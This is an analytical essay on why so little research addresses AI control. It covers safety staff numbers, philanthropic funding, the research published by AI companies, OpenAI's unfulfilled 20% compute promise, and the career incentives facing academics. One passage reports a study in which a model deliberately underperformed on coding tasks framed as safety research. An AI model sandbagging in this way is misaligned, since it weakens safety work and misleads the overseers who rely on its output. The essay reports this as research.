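More people have joined since the forum count, which listed 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. *The Alignment Project*, the institute's page about its grants for alignment research, now lists over 100. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are also expected to complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. If each fellowship lasts three months, that adds 500 to 625 full-time equivalents for the year, though the fellows are trainees and many won't stay in the field.

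### The share of AI researchers who work on safety

There is no agreed number of AI researchers in the world, so the share depends on who counts as one.

The number of AI researchers depends on whether the definition covers only people who publish at a leading conference, such as the 25,677 NeurIPS authors, or anyone with visible research output. Stanford HAI's figures for 21 countries in 2025 add up to about 523,000 AI authors and inventors, including 220,520 in the United States. The data do not cover China.

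*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similar figure of about 519,000 people in March 2026. But that figure covers only the United States, and it includes engineers who adapt and deploy AI systems as well as researchers. It would be a poor denominator for the share of the world's AI researchers who work on the control problem.

| Who counts as an AI researcher | Number | Share if 620 work on safety | Share if 1,240 do |
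|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | 25,677 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Authors and inventors in 21 countries, 2025 | about 523,000 | 0.12% | 0.24% |

With 620 safety staff, there is one for every 41 researchers under the narrow definition of a researcher and one for every 840 under the broad one. The choice of definition changes the ratio by a factor of 20, while doubling the number of safety staff would change it by a factor of two.

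The narrow definition almost certainly makes the share too high, because it leaves out every AI researcher who published elsewhere that year, while the 620 include many people who have never published at NeurIPS.

The broad definition omits China, where 41% of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample worked. If China had the same share of all authors and inventors, the total would be nearly 890,000 and the safety share about 0.07%. But the broad total also overstates research effort, because it counts people who spend only part of their time on research the same as full-time safety researchers.

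Probably between 0.1% and 5% of AI researchers work on technical safety, and I would not trust a more exact estimate. The share working on the control problem must be smaller.

It is also unclear whether the share is rising. One reader of the forum count noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the number of machine learning papers was doubling roughly every two years. The reader guessed from this that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than the staff of safety organisations. Yet safety's share of conference papers rose steeply over the same period. Both can be true because most of the new safety papers came from people outside safety organisations.

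### Grants for safety research

Money has grown faster than staff. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

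These totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (attracting and training people). Some of the money clearly goes to the control problem. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which helped establish AI control as a specialty, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Redwood had 10 technical staff in the forum count.

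Other grants are less closely related to the control problem, such as the $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Grants like this also make funding in 2026 look larger than it is, because a commitment counts in full in the year the funder makes it, even if the recipient spends the money later.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gathers figures for the other main funders. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information, and a few grants appear twice because funders give to each other.

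| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | AI safety grants, mostly recommended to wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | AI safety, as part of a wider programme |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
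| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly extreme risks from AI |

With the smaller funders, the total comes to about $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure of $250 million is the least certain, because it is the bulletin's estimate of what will go to AI safety, not a sum the foundation has promised. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promises at least $1 billion over a year for life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. Resilience includes preparing for biological threats as well as making models safer. The foundation describes the work on models as independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems.

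Public grants are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Its backers include two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, along with Canadian and Australian government bodies. Some of the money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcement also mentioned a second round, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026.

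The UK AI Security Institute announced 20 grants under its *Strengthening AI Resilience* scheme to protect systems such as hospitals, transport and financial markets from AI-related risks. Each grant was worth up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. The funded work is safety research in the broad sense, but little of it is likely to concern the control problem.

All these sums are tiny next to spending on AI itself. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Analytics Drift. Against that, the $500 million in grants comes to 0.17%:

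$285.9 billion ÷ $500 million ≈ 570

Investors put about $570 into AI for every dollar of philanthropic money for safety. This ratio doesn't compare capabilities research with safety research, because the investment also pays for computers, sales staff, products that merely use AI, and some of the companies' own safety teams. The investment figure also leaves out what established companies such as Google spend from their revenue, and all investment outside the United States.

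More money may not bring a proportional increase in research. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own lack of staff is the main limit on its grantmaking. Philanthropic funding for safety is set to more than triple between 2025 and 2026, but the number of experienced researchers can hardly grow that fast. Some of the extra money will go to computing power and higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget for.

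Future funding depends heavily on the AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock market listings. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for new donors but does not know how much they will give, or when. If the money comes from AI shares, a fall in their price would cut the budgets of the people trying to control the companies' systems.

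## Research inside the companies that build general AI

The companies whose shares may fund the next wave of safety grants also do their own safety research. They are a good test of the third proposition, that the concentration on narrow tasks explains why so little work addresses control. OpenAI's stated goal is general intelligence, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it too. If control research is still a small part of what these companies do, the reason must be something other than a focus on narrow tasks.

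The people who run these companies have talked publicly about the control problem for years, and they decide how to divide staff and computing power among projects. They can consider the whole system even if most of their employees don't, because they work on one part of it, such as a faster way to connect chips or a higher score on a coding test.

### Which safety research the companies publish

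*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is an early count of research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm, by accident or through misuse. It covers 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, found by searching the companies' websites and a preprint server, and assigns each to the one research area that fits it best.

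| Area | Papers | Share | What the research involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% | Using people's judgements to train models |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Working out what goes on inside a model |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Keeping models reliable on unusual inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Reducing any tendency to gather money or influence |
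| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Getting models to report accurately what they have learned |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Looking for safer alternatives to today's methods |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Building models that misbehave, in order to study them |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Preventing harm when AI systems interact |
| AI control | 0 | 0% | Safeguards meant to work on misaligned models |

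The zeros slightly understate how much research the companies do. Google DeepMind had published work on how AI systems cooperate, but the search missed it because of the papers' titles or the order of their authors. Companies also keep some safety research private, especially on robustness to attacks, because publishing it could help attackers.

Delaney and colleagues then considered three incentives for a company to do each kind of research. The first is reputation, since a company that people trust attracts customers and staff more easily. The second is regulation, because some research helps a company comply with existing or expected rules. The third is usefulness, because some safety research also improves the product. They left out the values of founders and employees. Reducing the risks of AI was an important motive for all three companies when they began, but it was unclear which research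 this would lead them to favour, and the pursuit of profit could grow stronger as the stakes rose.

Companies have all three incentives to train models with human feedback. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. If someone types "How do I descale a kettle?", it may produce three more questions about kettles, because lists of questions are common on the web. To change this, a company has people judge the model's answers, then adjusts the model to make the kind they preferred more likely. Researchers developed this method as a safety technique, but it also made models do what users ask, which is most of what customers pay for. A chatbot trained this way is less likely to insult people or explain how to commit a crime, so the method also protects the company's reputation and helps it with regulators.

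Once a safety method improves the product, a company will fund it as product development. That funding doesn't necessarily extend to the harder, related problem of how people can judge answers they don't fully understand. One proposal is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning and a person decides which is right. Debate bears much more directly on the control problem than teaching a chatbot to be helpful does, but in 2024 it was far from ready for products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods with quicker and surer returns. Their 39% figure covers both kinds of work, so it overstates how much of the research was about control.

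Companies have incentives to avoid some research. For example, a company might build a small model that deceives people to test whether safety training removes the deception. The results are unlikely to improve the product, and they could alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. The company could even lose a lawsuit because of them, since a court is more likely to find negligence if the company knew how its products might fail. Research on reducing power-seeking may make a product less useful, because a model that is reluctant to acquire resources or pursue a goal persistently may be worse at running a supply chain.

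Delaney and colleagues concluded that research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities funded it. They did not include AI control, although it had no papers either.

Commercial incentives don't explain everything in the table. More honest models would be easier to sell, yet only three papers were about honesty. Interpretability had 19, although customers hardly notice it and it benefits the product only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of those 19, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company's values and history might be the reason. Founders' values apparently have some influence on which research a company does, at least when acting on them costs little.

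### How much of the companies' research is about safety

The 80 papers show how the companies divided their safety research, but not how large it was beside everything else. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares the two for five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. A language model picked out the papers on safety and reliability, and each institution got credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. (The academic figure is 438 safety papers out of 3,578. Dividing by the 3,140 papers on other subjects gives 14%, which is too high.)

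Both shares are several times higher than the figure of about 3% for AI research as a whole. This gives the third proposition some support, since people who study general-purpose models seem to write about safety more often than people who study other kinds of AI. But part of the difference arises because the definition of safety includes work on privacy, bias and policy. Working for a company that is trying to build general intelligence seems to raise the share only a little, since the share among academics who study the same kind of model is not much lower.

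The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave little attention to several other subjects. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The companies published 9 papers on medical uses and 8 on misinformation, while the universities published 53 on each. Just 6 company papers concerned how models influence people's behaviour, and no paper from either group covered addiction or users who form relationships with chatbots.

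*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* offers two explanations. One is that a company has little reason to publish evidence of harms that customers could sue over. The other is that many company researchers see the model itself as the danger and give priority to speculative catastrophes over the harm that products do now. This second criticism is almost the reverse of the complaint from 2014. Both could be fair, because a company can work hard on aligning this year's chatbot without learning much about how to control a system more capable than its makers.

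Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to estimate safety's share of each company's research. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the title alone whether each was about safety. He then fitted a curve to each company's results over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. He concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023.

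I would not put much weight on these trends. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average only about six a year. A reader told Finke that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment website, which has many safety posts that appear nowhere else, and Finke accepted that the count needed a second version. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share even if it studies the safety of its language models as much as its rivals do.

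The second reader had a more general objection, which also applies to the 16%. The leading companies publish very little of their research on making language models more capable, because competitors would copy it, but they can often publish safety research without losing much. Publications therefore make safety look like a larger part of the work than it is. In March 2026, Bloomberg published a count that put 3.4% of employees at four companies in safety. This fits the explanation, though the total includes sales and office staff.

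### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. The company said that no solution existed yet, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which in practice means time on specialised chips.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said the team never got close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. According to these people, executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of chips held up its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 its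 two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The last reading fits what the team apparently received. In a 2026 New Yorker report quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote that the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest chips. OpenAI closed the team in the first year, before most of the compute would have been due under the last reading.

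Both articles rely mostly on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. According to the New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike, a named source, also called the team "a pretty effective retention tool".

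This is the strongest evidence against the third proposition as a full explanation. OpenAI's leaders had described the control problem in public, hired people to solve it and named the resources they needed. The company had the chips but used nearly all of them for something else. Nobody involved was distracted by narrow tasks, so such distraction cannot explain the neglect here. However, this is a single case that lasted less than a year, in a company going through a fight over who should run it.

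Fortune (2024) listed eight further departures among OpenAI's safety researchers by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. In response to Leike, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman said they wanted rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop, and harmony between safety and capabilities. Tech Brew reported that Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

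OpenAI did eventually take on a compute overhead of about 20% for safety. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company attributed the overhead to new monitoring, which it announced in August 2026 along with a pause in some of its training. Monitoring is a precaution with existing models, not research into controlling more capable ones. Still, the overhead gives OpenAI a good commercial reason to look for more efficient ways of monitoring, and some of that research would count as control research.

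### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This figure is more useful than any count of papers, but it covers only one week, and a large training run that week would have lowered safety's share even if safety researchers did the same work as usual. Compute may also understate the effort that goes into safety, because training a large model takes far more chips than studying the inside of a small one. Even so, a company that talks about safety more than most used about 94% of its research compute that week for other work.

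Six per cent of a large budget can be a lot of money. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The 6% applies only to research and development, not to the chips that serve customers. If half the spending had gone to research and the July week was typical, the cost of the safety work would be:

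$10 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 = $300 million

I assumed the half for this example. On that assumption, Anthropic's safety compute for one quarter cost more than half of what all the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Control research can therefore be a small share of the companies' work and still be large compared with the rest of the field, though some of the $300 million would have gone to safety work that has little to do with control.

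Anthropic's legal structure gives safety some protection but doesn't reserve any chips for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and its declared purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), read the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and it is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

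Competition of this kind is a rival explanation for the shortage of control research. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between companies and countries might be impossible to reconcile with safety. They have an interest in saying so, since it makes the shortage nobody's fault. But the explanation fits the OpenAI case, and it would apply just as well to a company that built only narrow tools.

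Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessors. METR, an outside group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has already had unusual access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge the conclusions.

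At the US government's request, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). OpenAI's Superalignment group was also an internal safety team, so the number of people and chips the new teams get will matter.

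### When models do the research

Counting safety staff made sense while people did all the research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. A company that wants more research of this kind can run more copies of the model instead of finding and training another scientist, as long as it has enough chips. Headcount then becomes less important relative to how the company allocates its chips.

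A simple formula shows how far the two can diverge. Let *a* be the fraction of research that models lead, *s* safety's share of the research that people lead, and *c* safety's share of the research that models lead. Then:

safety's share of all research = (1 − a) × s + a × c

Suppose that safety gets 5% of the human research but only 2% of the models' research. With models leading 26% of the work, safety's overall share is 4.2%. If models led 90%, it would fall to 2.3%, even if the company kept all its safety researchers. The effect could just as easily go the other way. A company with few safety staff could give 20% of its models' time to safety and soon have a larger safety programme than it could ever have built by hiring.

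The formula treats an hour of a model's work as equally productive on any subject. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. If the same gap held in everyday research, safety research would produce about five eighths as much finished work as capabilities research with the same computing power.

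Faster research also leaves less time for safety work on each new model. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A safety team that had not sped up its own work would get about half as much done on each advance before the next one arrived.

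*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a company divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research makes the company's service slower or more limited but doesn't delay new capabilities. Moving chips from capabilities research does delay them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which source harms customers less depends on how much they stand to gain when the company finishes building its most advanced systems. If they stand to gain a lot, taking chips from customers harms them less than a delay would. If the gain is small enough, taking some from capabilities research makes sense as well.

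In the main version of the model, taking chips from customers and giving most of them to safety research early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance instead, the chance falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best he got from rules that also cut capabilities research. They follow from the numbers he put into the model and aren't forecasts, and they depend on safety research reducing the danger. But they suggest that a company could do much more safety research without falling behind its rivals in capabilities, provided its customers accept worse service, though in a competitive market they might leave.

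Outsiders cannot currently tell which choice a company has made. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job it runs, including the chip-hours used and details such as the type of work and the model, and publish the totals. In their hypothetical example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute at full speed and 20% when the company deliberately slows down. They think their basic method would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. Somebody would also have to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, and training a model on human feedback would be hard to classify.

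## Why researchers choose other problems

A company that wants more control research can move staff and chips to it, but a university has much less say because academics mostly choose their own problems, within limits that funders, reviewers and supervisors set. Those limits could make the third proposition partly true after all. Years of work on a narrow task might leave a researcher unable to change subject, or convinced that there is nothing to worry about.

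### Papers and retraining

Suppose a doctoral student works on detecting pedestrians at night with a car's cameras. She has three years left of her degree, has read about the control problem, and wonders whether to switch to it.

An early-career researcher who works on the control of general AI would publish fewer papers, and she needs papers to get a job. Russell made a similar point about established researchers in 2014. According to GiveWell's notes, he thought attention to abstract long-term risks would take time from their current projects.

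Some evidence on how this affects students comes from another field. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers about AI projects for people with few resources, such as homeless people and subsistence farmers. One interviewee said that a doctoral student's peers could publish about three papers a year, while a student on such a project might spend months on engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper". Another got this kind of work into AI conferences by writing a paper about a new method and adding the field work as an application, which meant putting a lot of effort into improvements to the method that were of little use to anyone.

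A student who leaves an established subfield for control research faces the same uncertainty about how many papers she will publish. The comparison is imperfect because control research doesn't involve months of work with farmers.

A simple model shows what the move might cost. Let *T* be the years she has left, *r* the years she needs for retraining, *v* the papers she can write per year in vision, and *c* the papers she can write per year in control once she has retrained. Then:

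papers if she stays = T × v

papers if she moves = (T − r) × c

Take three papers a year in vision, as the interviewee suggested. Assume that retraining takes nine months and that she then writes two papers a year on control. She gets nine papers if she stays and four and a half if she moves. Moving makes sense only if she thinks a control paper is worth at least twice as much as a vision paper, whether to her career or to the world:

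break-even value of a control paper = (T × v) ÷ ((T − r) × c) = 9 ÷ 4.5 = 2

Narrow specialisation affects this result by lengthening the retraining, because the more specialised her training has been, the less of it she can reuse. Even if control papers were just as easy to write, nine months of retraining would leave her time for a quarter fewer papers.

A student who has not yet specialised has to learn some subject anyway, so she has no extra retraining to do. Her break-even value is *v* ÷ *c*, or 1.5 with the same numbers. Specialisation can therefore discourage people already in a subfield from switching, but it explains decades of neglect poorly, because new students without a specialism arrive every year. If most of them also chose other problems, something else must have put them off.

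A shortage of places to publish probably helped put researchers off working on control in 2014. The leading machine learning conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and now accept hundreds a year, so students no longer have to present safety work as something else. Only some of these papers are relevant to control, and the counts leave out rejected papers, so they can't be used to estimate a newcomer's chances of acceptance.

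Sociologists of science use the term *undone science* for research that some part of society needs but that scientific institutions leave without money or people. One researcher interviewed by Majumdar and colleagues said this happens because incentives affect researchers' motivation and also determine which projects seem viable. All 26 interviewees had published in their field, so the study leaves out anyone whom the incentives drove away.

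### Supervisors, money and large models

The student also needs a supervisor. Hers may have a grant that requires results on pedestrian detection. Even a sympathetic supervisor may not know enough about control to tell her whether an idea is new.

Suitable supervisors are probably easier to find than they used to be. Most recent safety papers have no visible connection to the established safety organisations, so much of this work must be happening in ordinary departments. But a particular student's department may have no one doing it, and a supervisor who works on tricking chatbots may not be much help with controlling systems more capable than people.

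A lack of grants was a serious obstacle in 2014. Dietterich expected that grants would interest more academics in studying safety, but warned that proposals might be hard to evaluate. According to GiveWell's notes, he hoped that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, would eventually pay for safety research. Russell doubted that either the foundation or DARPA would do so until researchers had a technical framework. He suggested a one- or two-week retreat for about a dozen researchers, and expected that they would then need a few years to publish the framework and get some useful results.

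So researchers needed funding to do the work, but couldn't get it until they had already done some. Philanthropists have since changed that. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving, now has a greater shortage of people than of money, so funding is probably no longer the main barrier, at least for people who already have the skills. A grant can pay the student's salary while she retrains, but she still loses the papers she would have written in those nine months.

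Access to large models is a newer problem. A computer vision student can do useful work with a couple of graphics cards, but companies decide who may look inside the most capable general-purpose models. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. One respondent complained that only rich organisations could afford the computing power for large models, which shut everyone else out of the research. Fewer than 1% named cost as their main worry about AI, but a majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities.

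Nobody faced this barrier in 2014, because there were no such models to study. The student can get round it by experimenting on small models, but her results may not hold for the large ones.

### Reputation

Russell also thought the subject suffered from its associations. For years, the idea that highly advanced machines might harm humanity had been confined to science fiction and a fringe of the AI community whose members usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some researchers still did not consider it a serious area of study.

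Other researchers were defensive. They had devoted their careers to the benefits of AI and sometimes took a warning about its risks as an attack by people who disliked technology. Russell believed they had misjudged their own interests. He argued that society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe, so reckless deployment would deprive researchers of the benefits they were defending.

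In the late 1990s he ran a workshop, "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that most AI researchers did not want to consider where major advances would lead in the long term. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, later convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to Russell, the panel mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. Dietterich, a panel member, found the meeting interesting but told GiveWell that it had few concrete results.

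Concern about control is much more respectable now, and it is not limited to a fringe without technical credentials. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

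But the student's prospects at a university depend on other academics, some of whom are still sceptical about general AI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among researchers who did not think it inevitable, 10% said hype was their biggest worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who thought it was inevitable. A hiring committee with a few of these sceptics on it might see a thesis on controlling machines that outdo people at everything as more hype.

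Two further obstacles on Russell's list were the fragmentation of the AI community, which had no single international body to set guidelines, and the lack of a technical framework, which he considered the key obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly removes the first. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed to it, as did people from governments and civil society. Russell and several leading Chinese scientists are on its steering committee.

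A list of this kind helps a newcomer find a question that other people consider worth answering. It is less than the framework Russell had in mind, because people can agree on what to study without agreeing on how to measure progress. The newcomer may have to spend her first six months arguing about what would count as an improvement.

### Whether researchers accept the argument

Obstacles like these matter only to researchers who want to change fields. A researcher may also stay with machine vision because she has never heard the argument for studying control, or has heard it and thinks it is wrong. Surveys can partly separate these explanations.

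AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine learning researchers several times since 2016. Some of its questions concern Russell's summary of his own argument. Russell argues that when a situation has *n* variables and a system's objective depends on only *k* of them, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. The household assistant with the grocery bill is an example, since its objective covers the cost of food but not whether anyone eats. Russell writes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

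Respondents then say whether the argument points at an important problem and how valuable it is to work on that problem today, compared with other problems in AI. In a separate question, they say how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| The problem is at least moderately important | 70% | 82% | 86% |
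| Work on it today is less valuable than other work | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| Equally valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

Most of the 2016 figures come from the blog Slate Star Codex, which gives 47% for the last row. The 49% in that row and the 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The 2023 figures come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

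Opinion has clearly shifted since 2016, when 22% of respondents called work on the problem "much less valuable" and another 41% called it "less valuable". Most of the shift happened by the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so the publicity around chatbots can't have caused most of it. The 2023 survey covered authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest.

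AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but, in its latest account of the project, still describes those results as coming soon. In a newer survey, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions are too different to show a trend, and someone can want AI to slow down without wanting to work on control.

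#### Researchers who do not know the argument

The AI Impacts surveys can't show how many researchers are unaware of Russell's argument, because respondents read a summary of it before they answer. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in early 2025, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gather resources. This idea is the second half of Russell's argument as AI Impacts summarises it.

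Some people who didn't know the term may still have known the idea, and 111 people is a small sample. But the result fits what researchers told AI Impacts in 2023, when only about 10% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Many who called Russell's problem important had probably not thought about it much before.

Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that Field's experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The second group took the risk of human extinction much more seriously. Narrow work could plausibly affect which group a researcher joins, since someone whose programs have only labeled photographs has good reason to think of AI as a tool.

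#### Researchers who reject it

Outright rejection of Russell's argument has become uncommon. The share of respondents who said it did not point at a real or important problem fell from 30% in 2016 to 14% by 2023.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also gives some idea of the reasons. It asked whether people's concerns over AI risk arose from misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 118 people who answered, 74 described the misunderstandings they had in mind. Their most common complaint was that worried people underestimated how far away general AI was. Others said that people overestimated what AI could already do, expected machines to rule or fight humanity, or had watched too many films.

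Grace (2017), who led the survey, thought that several of these answers expressed a single view. On this view, the AI of the time did well on a few carefully specified problems but often failed on slight variations of them, and nobody knew how to build a general system, so human-level AI had to be extremely far away. This led Grace to conclude that general AI was probably further off than she had thought.

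This is the best evidence in the surveys for the third proposition. The researchers worked on narrow systems and knew those systems' limitations well, and many concluded that controlling general systems was not their concern. General-purpose models have since removed most of the basis for that conclusion. Even so, 55% of respondents in 2023 still thought concerns about AI risk were entirely or largely due to misunderstandings. The question doesn't specify whose concerns, so a respondent could accept Russell's argument and still think most newspaper readers were worried about the wrong thing.

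Grace suspected that beneath the disagreement about dates was another about how far ahead to worry about a problem. Many researchers assume that nobody should worry about a problem decades before it arrives, so they think anyone who does worry must expect it soon. These researchers don't dispute Russell's argument, only the suggestion that they should act now.

#### Researchers who accept it and work on something else

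The figures make it possible to work out a minimum for this group. In 2023, 30% of respondents rated work on Russell's problem as less valuable than other work. Even if all of the 14% who dismissed the problem were among them, the rest must have accepted that it was at least moderately important:

accepted the problem but rated the work less valuable ≥ 30% − 14% = 16%

By the same calculation, at least 33% of respondents in 2016 (63% − 30%) thought that Russell had identified an important problem but that other AI problems were more valuable to work on. The true figures are probably higher, because some of those who dismissed the problem may have rated work on it as equally valuable.

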